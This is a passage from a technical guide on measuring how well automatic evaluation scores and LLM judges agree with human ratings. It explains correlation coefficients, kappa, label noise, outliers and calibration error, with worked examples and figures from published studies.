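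The biserial correlation corrects for the cut by dividing the point-biserial correlation by this ceiling. *Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of an online statistics guide, gives the example of 100 salespeople split into equal groups of high and low performers. Their job-knowledge scores had a point-biserial correlation of 0.245 with the split. The correction raises this to 0.307, an estimate of the correlation between job knowledge and sales performance before the split. For the ten answers above, the correction would raise 0.34 to about 0.43.

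The biserial correction makes sense only if a roughly normal scale underlies the label. If an automatic check outputs 1 for every successful refund and 0 for every failed one, its point-biserial correlation with the true outcome is 1. If half of the refunds succeeded, its biserial correlation would be an impossible 1.25.

### Rank correlations and kappa

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores and human ratings follow a straight line. If a similarity score rises steeply between ratings of 1 and 3 and then levels off, *r* is below 1 even when the score puts every answer in the same order as the ratings. Rank correlations depend only on the order.

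Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the difference between an answer's two ranks and *n* is the number of answers. Kendall's *τ* is the number of pairs of answers in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a score ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so *τ* = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Because the same rankings can give different values, a *τ* from one study is not comparable with a *ρ* from another.

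Ties complicate both measures. On a scale from 1 to 5, 100 answers must share five ratings, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that so many ties make rank correlations hard to interpret. The usual version of Kendall's measure, *τ*-b, adjusts for ties but doesn't remove the problem. For the ten yes/no labels above, *τ*-b is 0.24, and even a score that separated the two groups perfectly would reach only 0.73. The rank-biserial correlation suits yes/no labels better because it counts only pairs with different labels. It is (16 − 8)/24 = 0.33 for the ten answers and would be 1 for perfect separation.

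Cohen's *κ*, which corrects agreement for chance, compares two sets of verdicts, such as pass and fail. To use it with a similarity score, the developer has to choose a threshold, which can strongly affect *κ*. If scores of at least 0.75 count as acceptable, the verdicts match the human labels for six of the ten answers. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so *κ* = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17. With a threshold of 0.70, seven verdicts match and *κ* rises to 0.35. The point-biserial correlation is the same at both thresholds because it is calculated from the scores themselves.

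*κ* also depends on how common each verdict is. Elangovan and colleagues looked at comparisons between two chatbots, Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, in which people nearly always preferred GPT-3.5. On the 26 comparisons where the human raters were unanimous, GPT-4 as an LLM judge chose the same winner 85% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 92%. Yet Fleiss's *κ*, a version for several raters, was slightly below zero for both judges. A judge that always picked GPT-3.5 would have agreed just as often, so we cannot tell from these data whether the two judges could recognise the exceptions. If the aim is only to find the better chatbot, Elangovan and colleagues recommend Randolph's *κ*, which treats all verdicts as equally likely by chance. It was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

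The table shows which measure suits which kind of label.

| Human label | Automatic result | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Number, such as a cosine similarity | Point-biserial correlation, with AUC |
| Yes/no | Yes/no | *κ*, with the plain percentage of agreement |
| Preference between two answers | Preference | *κ*, with the plain percentage of agreement |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Number | Spearman's *ρ* or Kendall's *τ*-b |
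| Rating from 1 to 5 | Rating from 1 to 5 | *τ*-b or a *κ* that penalises large gaps more, with the average size of the gap |
| Average per model | Average per model | Pearson's *r* and Kendall's *τ*, with a plot |

Reporting more than one measure takes little extra work. *CausalScore* (2024), for example, gives Pearson, Spearman and point-biserial correlations. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests LLM judges by first computing *r*, then checking whether a judge's average *κ* with people is within one standard deviation of the average *κ* between people (0.801).

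### Noisy human labels

Random errors in the labels lower *r* even if the score is perfect. Suppose half of 100 answers are good, and raters mislabel five good answers and five bad ones. The group labelled good contains 45 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the group labelled bad contains 45 bad answers and 5 good ones. The gap between the two groups' mean scores shrinks by a fifth, so a correlation of 0.45 falls to 0.36.

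Labelling errors lower the correlation more when bad answers are rare. If 950 of 1,000 answers are good and raters mislabel a tenth of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones, they label 95 good answers and 45 bad ones as bad. A correlation of 0.21 then falls to 0.11.

For ratings on a scale, the rule is:

observed *r* = *r* with noise-free labels × √reliability

Müller and colleagues found that satisfaction ratings had a reliability of 0.30 for a single rater and 0.69 for the average of about five. At those reliabilities, a perfect automatic score could reach a correlation of only √0.30 ≈ 0.55 with a single rater and √0.69 ≈ 0.83 with the average. A score that would correlate at 0.60 with noise-free ratings would correlate at 0.33 with one rater and 0.50 with the average.

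The highest correlation a program could reach with the average human rating can be well above what a single human rater reaches. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) calculates both figures for ratings of how fluently people speak a second language. The average of 80 raters was so reliable that a perfect program could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it. For a single trained rater, the expected correlation was about 0.60 and the measured one was 0.62. A program that scored 0.70 would therefore predict the average better than one rater but fall well short of the maximum. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports both figures, and estimates the human one by comparing each rater with the average of the others.

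In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Because the raters agreed so closely, random differences between them could explain very little of their disagreement with the LLM judges.

The formula also assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to errors in the score. If human ratings and automatic scores are both too high for long answers, this shared bias raises the correlation instead of lowering it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar assumption to correct a judge's estimated error rates for mistakes in the human labels. Without such a correction, those rates measure the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth.

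Noise lowers the correlation between a score and human labels, but it can also make the score look better in comparison with people. Elangovan and colleagues showed this using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's *α*, which is similar to *κ* but allows more than two raters.

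| Items | Agreement between people | Agreement of the judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of the five agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Much of the judge's apparent parity with a person in the first row comes from items on which people disagreed with each other. Human–human agreement is easy to match on these items because, when two people give different labels, even a random third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other.

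Human agreement in the second row is 1.00 because Elangovan and colleagues chose only items that all the human annotators labelled the same way, so a judge that made even one mistake would score lower than the humans. The more useful finding is that the judge got 11% of these apparently clear cases wrong. A developer can measure this error rate only by collecting several labels per item and looking at the unanimous items separately.

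*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether chatbots abandon correct positions under attack. Two people labelled the same 30 items, and their agreement was low, with a *κ* of 0.395. The LLM judge's *κ* with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases, which fits the finding that most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But agreement this low between people could also hide the judge's mistakes on clear cases.

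Some items have more than one correct rating. If a human rater has to choose just one, a judge can be penalised for choosing another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that common validation methods select a judge that performs 34% worse than the one selected when researchers allow for multiple correct ratings.

### Single answers and averages

Averaging also raises correlations, because random errors cancel out. Suppose differences between models account for a tenth of the variance in both human ratings and automatic scores, and the rest is unrelated noise. At the answer level, *r* is 0.10. If researchers average 100 answers per model, the variance of the noise falls to a hundredth, and *r* between the averages is 1 / (1 + 9/100) = 0.92, even though the score is still almost useless for judging a single answer.

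*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares LLM judges' ratings of models' personality traits with people's ratings. Across 300 single samples of behaviour, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but agreement on deference remained poor. Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove a consistent difference in what LLM judges and people count as deferent.

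Besides averaging, researchers can choose which answers to compare with which. Here are made-up human ratings and automatic scores, both from 1 to 5, for three models on two questions:

| | Question 1: human, score | Question 2: human, score | Average: human, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Model B | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Model C | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, define four ways to compute a correlation from such a table, and they give very different results:

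| What researchers correlate | *r* |
|---|---|
| All six answers together | −0.2 |
| The three models' answers to each question, averaged over questions | 1 |
| Each model's answers to the two questions, averaged over models | −1 |
| One average per model | 1 |

This score ranks the models perfectly but is higher for question 1, whereas people preferred the answers to question 2. A similarity score could behave like this if question 1 asked for a fact and question 2 for a boat name, since good names rarely resemble the reference answer. Developers could use such a score to choose a model, but it would be very bad at finding a model's worst answers. If a study reported only "a correlation of 1 with human judgement", developers could not tell which of these tasks the score suits. Correlations over groups of conversations, as in *SimulatorArena*, fall between the answer level and the system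 level, and they depend on how researchers form the groups.

Gao and colleagues compared 32 automatic scores on six datasets, using each of the four groupings with the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. On a summarisation dataset, each of the 12 combinations ranked the scores differently, and the choice of grouping mattered more than the choice of coefficient. Pearson's *r* over all answers was best at distinguishing between two scores and gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half.

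Harshvardhan and Ranjan, by contrast, call the use of Pearson's *r* on ratings a common error. In their simulations, *r* was about 0.05 too low when the true correlation between two five-point ratings was 0.60. The two findings are compatible because coarse ratings lower *r* for every score tested on them. This matters when estimating the true strength of a relationship, but less when ranking scores on the same dataset.

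System-level correlations also use few data points, one per model. With five models, an *r* of 0.90 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99, even if each model's score is an average over thousands of answers.

### Very bad models and close contests

One very bad model can create a high system-level correlation. Suppose people rate four models 70, 71, 72 and 73 out of 100, and their similarity scores are 0.81, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.82. The correlation is exactly 0. Adding a fifth model with a rating of 40 and a score of 0.50 raises *r* to 0.99, even though the scores only separate that model from the other four. Rank correlations are less sensitive, but *ρ* still rises from 0 to 0.50 and *τ* from 0 to 0.40.

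Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found such cases in the results of the translation conference WMT from 2019. They looked for models with unusual human ratings as follows:

1. Find the median human rating.
2. Find each model's distance from the median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483.
3. Divide each model's distance from the median rating by the result, and remove the model if the answer is above 2.5.

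In the example with five models, the median rating is 71 and the median distance from it is 1. The bad model is 31 points away, which gives 31/1.483 ≈ 21, so the method removes it. The largest value for any other model is 1.3. The method uses medians because an extreme model would distort a mean and standard deviation. It ignores the automatic scores because a model with an ordinary human rating and a very inaccurate score is evidence against the score, so researchers should keep it.

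Removing the outliers changed some of the WMT correlations dramatically:

| Languages and score | All models | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 is a semantic similarity score that compares a translation with the original text instead of a reference. Its 0.92 correlation with human judgement for English to German depended entirely on two of the 22 models. In the last row, BLEU had overrated a bad model, and removing that model hid BLEU's mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the correlation both with and without outliers and to plot the data.

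Developers often have to choose between models of similar quality, where correlations tend to be weakest. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a claim that an LLM judge could replace people in comparisons of search systems. Kendall's *τ* between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.89 over all 75 systems. It was about 0.84 without the 15 weakest systems and 0.51 among the best 20, where the judge and the human assessors ordered 24% of pairs differently. The system that the judge ranked first was fifth in the human ranking.

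Mathur and colleagues found little evidence that automatic scores fail particularly on strong translation systems. When they computed correlations for groups of neighbouring models all the way up the ranking, the results were unstable everywhere. Models that are close in quality differ by little more than noise, so even a second group of human raters might reorder them. Clarke and Dietz concede that noise could explain some of their result too, since people had judged only 27 queries. Single ratings can also be too close together to rank reliably. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), people and the judge both gave nearly top marks on one criterion, which left too little variation for a meaningful rank correlation.

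A developer comparing two similar models needs to know how large a difference in score has to be before people notice it. Mathur and colleagues examined pairs of translation models and found that a BLEU gain of one or two points, typical of published papers, corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the human ratings and the automatic scores each support one model in a pair over the other. A terrible model has limited influence on this measure, because confidence that it is worse cannot exceed 100%.

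### Scores that are consistently too high

Adding the same amount to every score does not change *r*, *ρ* or *τ*. Suppose five users rate their conversations 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a simulated user rates the same conversations 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. All three correlations are 1, but the simulated ratings are two points too high. If the developer plans to release the assistant once its average rating reaches 7, the simulated average of 8 would lead to its release even though the real average is 6.

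The mean absolute error detects this. It is the average distance between the automatic score and the human label, ignoring the sign:

mean absolute error = (|*a*₁ − *h*₁| + |*a*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *hₙ*|) / *n*

Here *a* is an automatic score and *h* is a human rating of the same answer, so the error in the example is 2. Both have to be on the same scale, so a developer would need to convert one to the other's scale before comparing a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a rating of 4.

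A constant overestimate does no harm if the developer only wants to know which of two models is better, but real overestimates are rarely constant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulated users often rate more favourably than people. If they add two points to the score of a model that writes confidently and nothing to the score of one that hedges, they can reverse the models' order. *FindLink* (2026) gives an example of uneven errors by an LLM judge. Across 12 systems, the judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.958 with people's and a mean absolute error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 5, but one system, Hunyuan-7B, received 3.48 from people and 2.25 from the judge.

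A low mean absolute error is not enough either. If people give four answers a 4 and one answer a 1, a program that always outputs 4 has an error of only 0.6, though it misses the only bad answer. A higher correlation can also come with a larger error. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge's coherence score had a *ρ* of 0.67 and an error of 1.75 against human ratings of how well answers preserved nuance. Against human ratings of coherence, *ρ* was 0.36 and the error was 0.44. These correlations are uncertain, because a *p*-value reported in the same analysis implies that it had only about five data points.

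For success rates, *Lost in Simulation* uses a calibration error. It divides tasks into levels of difficulty and compares the assistant's success rate with real and simulated users at each level:

calibration error = *w*₁|*H*₁ − *S*₁| + *w*₂|*H*₂ − *S*₂| + … + *wₘ*|*Hₘ* − *Sₘ*|

*H* is the success rate with people, *S* is the rate with simulated users, and *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. The researchers ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated user. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, and had people do those 18 tasks.

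With participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The assistant succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. These errors have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel out in an overall success rate. Across all six levels, the average was 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users.

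Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks in the 0% group were therefore probably ones the assistant could sometimes solve, and it would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulated user. Similarly, it would probably have done worse on some tasks in the 100% group. Rerunning the simulation on the chosen tasks, and using only the new results for *S*, would show how much of the 15.1 points is a real difference between people and simulated users.

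## Similarity scores compared with human ratings of the same answers

Researchers usually test a similarity score by having people rate a fixed set of answers and correlating their ratings with the scores of the same answers. Because the people and the program assess the same text, a low correlation can't come from one conversation having gone better than another. One set of human ratings can also be used to compare many scoring methods, including LLM judges.

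Studies have found correlations between similarity scores and human ratings from about 0 to 0.97. For BERTScore, the correlation was −0.04 in one study and 0.94 in another. The two studies differed in the task, the kind of label, and whether the researchers correlated single answers or averages.

### Chatbot replies in 2016

Chatbot researchers once relied heavily on BLEU and ROUGE. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, checked whether this was justified. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: a random one from elsewhere in the data, three chosen or written by different chatbot models, and one from a human annotator. The 100 replies in each dataset ranged fairly evenly in quality from bad to good.

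Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'. The median *κ* was about 0.55, which is moderate agreement. The table gives Spearman's *ρ* between the scores and the human ratings of single replies.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (words and two-word phrases) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
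| BLEU-4 (phrases of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of the word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Closest match for each word's embedding | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Most extreme values of the word embeddings | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the scores correlated significantly with the human ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter the correlations were mostly weak, and some of BLEU-2's lead came from punctuation and common words such as "the". When Liu and colleagues removed these, its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU scores also depended on the length of the reply. The single-word version averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the others, while the human ratings were almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

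The last row of the table compares ratings averaged over 11 or 12 people, so a single rater would probably not reach 0.95. It does show that the ratings were reliable and that noise in them cannot explain the low correlations.

On Ubuntu, the averaged-embedding score had a slightly negative correlation with people's ratings of single replies. A developer could still mistake it for a measure of quality, because a neural network that picks replies scored 0.65 and a simple keyword search scored 0.54, with narrow confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a score on a new task before checking it against human judgement on that task.

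These scores used older embeddings, which ignore a word's context. Liu and colleagues thought the scores mainly measured whether a reply was on topic. In one example, a sad Twitter user asks whether a friend really wants to hear a long story. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day and the user is welcome. People rated the reply "i 'm just so happy for you" poorly, but it scored well, probably because "happy" and "welcome" have similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues hoped embeddings of whole sentences would do better.

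### SemScore and averages per model

SemScore uses such embeddings. Aynetdinov and Akbik tested it on 252 instructions, ranging from suggesting blog posts to solving logic problems, with reference answers written by human experts. People graded the answers of twelve models from A to D. The grades for eight of the models came from an earlier study. One expert did most of the grading for the other four, which included GPT-4, and a second expert checked a sample.

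Aynetdinov and Akbik then averaged the human grades and the automatic scores over all 252 instructions. Their system-level correlations are therefore calculated from only 12 pairs of averages, although people graded about 3,000 answers.

| Score | Kendall's *τ* | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 |
| BARTScore (how probable a network finds one text given the other) | 0.788 | 0.621 |
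| BLEU | 0.667 | 0.865 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| DiscoScore (coherence of the text) | 0.364 | 0.583 |
| LLM judge, GPT-3.5-instruct | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4 (11 models) | 0.855 | 0.863 |

SemScore's lead over BERTScore is tiny. Among the 66 possible pairs of the twelve models, SemScore ranks 62 in the same order as people do, and BERTScore ranks 61. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for *r* overlap, at 0.89 to 0.99 for SemScore and 0.81 to 0.98 for BERTScore. When Aynetdinov and Akbik computed both scores with the same underlying network, SemScore had the higher *τ* but BERTScore had the higher *r*.

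The 12 models also differ enormously in quality. At the bottom are the original GPT-3 and LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions and which people graded very low. Almost any sensible score can separate these from GPT-4. The published rankings show less agreement among the five models that people graded best:

| Score | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking, out of 10 |
|---|---|
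| SemScore | 8 |
| BERTScore | 7 |
| ROUGE-L | 5 |
| BLEU | 0 |

BLEU ranked the five best models in exactly the reverse order of the human ratings, although its correlation with those ratings over all 12 models was 0.865. A developer using BLEU to choose between any two of those five would have picked the one that people rated lower.

The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that SemScore can rank models of very different quality. It doesn't establish whether SemScore scores good answers higher than bad ones, because the averages don't show how well the scores and grades matched on single answers.

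### Point-biserial correlations with preferences

*CausalScore* used a point-biserial correlation to compare automatic scores with people's preferences between two replies. The study used 100 conversations from each of three datasets: everyday dialogues (DREAM), emotional support (ESConv) and chats over several sessions (MSC). Each conversation had four possible next replies, one from a person and three from chatbot models. Four replies form six pairs, which makes 600 comparisons per dataset and 1,800 in all.

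Sixteen students, all native English speakers, labelled the pairs of replies, with three students per pair. They chose which reply was more relevant, specific, empathetic and consistent, and which was better overall. They could also answer that both replies were good or both bad. Krippendorff's *α* between annotators was 0.67.

A preference is not yet a yes/no label for a single answer, and an automatic score belongs to one reply rather than a pair. The researchers therefore converted both:

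1. If an annotator preferred reply A, the label is 1. If the annotator preferred reply B, it is 0. Verdicts of "both good" and "both bad" drop out.
2. The program subtracts the automatic score of reply B from that of reply A.
3. The point-biserial correlation compares the labels with these differences.

In one conversation, a man asked about the rent of a flat. One model replied, "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money", and another asked whether he would like to see the flat. The replies' BERTScores were 0.855 and 0.846, a difference of 0.009. An annotator who found the first reply more relevant would label that difference 1.

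The researchers shuffled the order of the replies, so about half of the labels should be 1, which keeps an uneven split from lowering the correlation. However, leaving out the ties removes many of the closest comparisons, which probably makes the scores look somewhat better than they would on all pairs.

The table gives the point-biserial correlations for relevance and for overall preference.

| Score | Relevance: DREAM | Relevance: ESConv | Relevance: MSC | Overall: DREAM | Overall: ESConv | Overall: MSC |
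|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.027 | −0.053 | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE | −0.015 | 0.045 | 0.090 | −0.040 | −0.044 | −0.010 |
| METEOR | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.087 | −0.053 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| BERTScore | −0.003 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.103 | −0.035 | 0.052 |
| BLEURT | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.011 | −0.161 | 0.112 |
| Perplexity | 0.043 | −0.073 | −0.053 | 0.032 | 0.100 | −0.022 |
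| GRADE | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| DEAM | −0.121 | −0.011 | −0.007 | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| DEnsity | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 0.042 | 0.119 |
| CausalScore | 0.363 | 0.402 | 0.316 | 0.511 | 0.411 | 0.492 |

The first five scores compare a reply with a reference, and the rest don't use one. Perplexity measures how improbable the reply is under a language model, while GRADE, DEAM and DEnsity are dialogue scores based on trained classifiers.

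If the labels are evenly split and the differences are normally distributed, a point-biserial correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an AUC of about 56%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. BERTScore and BLEURT each reached a correlation of 0.10 on only one dataset. CausalScore's correlation of 0.511 corresponds to an AUC of about 80%.

The near-zero correlations for similarity scores may be partly due to the choice of reference. In the example about the flat, the human reply was also the reference, so its BERTScore was 1.0, while the three model replies scored between 0.843 and 0.855. If the human reply was always the reference, half of all comparisons were between the reference and a model's reply. The reference automatically gets the higher similarity score in these pairs, so the correlation would have been clearly positive if people had usually preferred the human reply. The low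 correlations suggest that they often didn't.

CausalScore estimates how strongly a reply depends on earlier messages. One classifier picks out the messages the reply seems to respond to. A second takes these messages in pairs and estimates whether the reply still depends on one once the other is known. The score is the average of the two classifiers' estimates. The second classifier matters most, since removing it lowers the overall correlation on DREAM from 0.511 to 0.303.

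CausalScore had an advantage over the similarity scores and the LLM judges because its classifiers were trained on human annotations of conversations from the same three datasets. Its correlations may be lower on other kinds of conversation. The LLM judges also rated replies on a five-point scale, which produces many ties. For example, GPT-4 gave a 1 to all three model replies about the flat, even though one put the rent at $6,487,258 and people saw clear differences in relevance.

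The choice of coefficient made a large difference too. For overall preference on DREAM, the researchers also totalled the same annotators' votes for each reply and correlated the totals with CausalScore. This gave a Pearson's *r* of 0.33 and a Spearman's *ρ* of 0.42, compared with the point-biserial correlation of 0.51.

A fourth measure was Krippendorff's *α*, computed with each automatic score included as an additional annotator. BLEU reached 0.44 for overall preference on DREAM, although its point-biserial correlation was 0.01. This is probably because *α* includes the three human annotators' agreement with each other, which does not depend on the automatic score.

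### Ratings of similarity and ratings of quality

Similarity scores agree much better with human ratings when people are asked to rate similarity. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how consistently a model answers a repeated prompt. They had three small models answer 100 prompts ten times each, and paired each answer with the other nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 4,500 pairs. They then asked 2,976 online participants to rate five pairs each for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers averaged these ratings after removing the highest and the lowest.

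Over all pairs, Spearman's *ρ* with the human ratings was 0.75 for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which embeds each whole answer and compares the embeddings. BLEU reached 0.74, ROUGE 0.73 and BERTScore 0.71. Simple word overlap did nearly as well as embeddings here, although it was almost useless for predicting preferences between chatbot replies.

Repeated answers probably raised these figures. Only 756 of the 1,000 answers were distinct, and the correlations seem to include pairs of identical answers. Any similarity score would rate such a pair as high as possible, and so would almost any person.

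A correlation of 0.75 with perceived similarity still says little about quality, because ten answers can all make the same mistake. In the rice example, ten versions of "No, never freeze cooked rice" would be very similar and all wrong. To use similarity as a measure of quality, a developer needs two things to be true. The score must match what people regard as similar, and answers that people regard as similar to the reference must be better. If the score is related to quality only through perceived similarity, the correlations multiply:

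*r*(score, quality) = *r*(score, perceived similarity) × *r*(perceived similarity, quality)

If the first correlation is 0.75 and the second is 0.30, the score's correlation with quality is only about 0.23. A better embedding model can improve the first correlation, but even a perfect one would raise the result only to 0.30. Improving the second requires better references, more references, or questions with fewer good answers.

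### Questions with few good answers

Similarity to a reference should indicate quality better when good answers can't differ much. Wu and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this, because half of their prompts were questions about a short story and half were real messages to chatbots. The table gives the range of *ρ* across the four similarity scores and the average answer length in tokens.

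| Model | Story questions: length | Story questions: *ρ* | Real prompts: length | Real prompts: *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19 | 0.82–0.83 | 37 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Llama | 19 | 0.84–0.91 | 46 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Mistral | 49 | 0.53–0.66 | 134 | 0.51–0.57 |

The correlations were mostly lower on the real prompts, but answer length may explain this just as well as open-endedness. Mistral gave longer answers to the story questions than the other two models did, and its correlations on those questions were about as low as the other models' correlations on the real prompts. Because the labels are ratings of similarity, these results concern only the first of the two correlations in the formula.

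In *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science*, McGinness, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) compared similarity scores with expert marks of correctness. They had language models extract information from scientific papers, and a researcher in the field marked the answers. In the first case study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered eight questions about each of ten papers on food systems. Many answers were only a few words long, such as "Obesity".

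Cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's answer and the expert's answer had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 with human marks. An older method that averages fixed word embeddings had a correlation of −0.07. Capital letters alone could reduce the older method's similarity score to 0.3. In another case study, on selecting papers for a review, the newer embeddings had correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 on a set of 14 papers and 0.44 to 0.69 on a set of 20, where the estimates were much less certain.

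These values don't appear to be point-biserial correlations, which would require the experts to have marked every answer either right or wrong. Some of the accuracy figures, such as 65% on a question about ten papers, imply that they also gave half marks.

A correlation of 0.48 is much higher than those for chatbot replies, but similarity scores can still be seriously misleading. On a question about synergies in food systems, the expert marked only 10% of GPT-4's answers correct, yet their average cosine similarity to the expert's answers was 0.81. On a question about constraints, all of GPT-4's answers were correct, and the average was 0.84. Both questions called for long answers, and GPT-4 wrote two to three times as many words as the expert. Nearly all the similarities in the case studies fell between 0.7 and 0.95, so 0.8 was a low score.

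Translation is the classic favourable case for word overlap, because the original text limits what a good translation can mean and leaves mainly the wording open. Liu and colleagues expected word overlap to work better on such tasks. At the 2019 translation conference WMT, BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.81 with human judgement for English to German, even after Mathur and colleagues removed the outliers. This correlation is between averages, so the task may not explain the whole difference between it and BLEU's results on single Twitter replies. A fairer comparison is with BLEU's correlation of 0.865 across Aynetdinov and Akbik's 12 models, which was no lower than the translation figure, although including two very weak models raised it.

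Even long texts can have few good versions if the format is strict enough. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German law exams. A solution has to name the legal rule, define its conditions, apply them to the facts and state the result, and good solutions to the same case often cite the same statutes. The study collected three solutions to each of 15 cases, one by a person without AI, one by a person with AI and one by a language model. Three graders marked each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing where it came from.

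Legal experts disagree a lot about such marks. The highest and lowest of the three marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The mean of the three was more reliable than a single mark, with a reliability of 0.84, so a perfect automatic score could reach a correlation of about √0.84 ≈ 0.92 with it. The table gives each automatic score's Pearson correlation (*r*) with that mean.

| Score | *r* | Number of solutions |
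|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.72 | 45 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 45 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 45 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 | 22 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 15 |
| Cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings | 0.32 | 22 |

Word overlap worked far better here than on chatbot replies, and cosine similarity, the method behind SemScore, came last. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.01 for the 15 solutions by language models. A likely reason is that these solutions averaged from about 700 to over 2,300 words, and compressing so much text into one list of numbers loses detail. Two solutions to the same case also have similar embeddings because they share a subject. MoverScore uses embeddings too, but it preserves more detail by matching individual words.

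The samples are too small to rank the metrics reliably. The approximate 95% confidence interval for cosine similarity runs from −0.12 to 0.65, and the one for METEOR from 0.54 to 0.84. MoverScore's 0.85 comes from fewer than half of the solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for word overlap.

The human marks in this study were also biased towards agreeing with similarity scores, because the graders used a marking scheme based on the reference solution and so were partly judging similarity to it. Longer solutions tended to get better marks and to overlap more with the reference, which explains some but not all of the correlation between marks and similarity scores.

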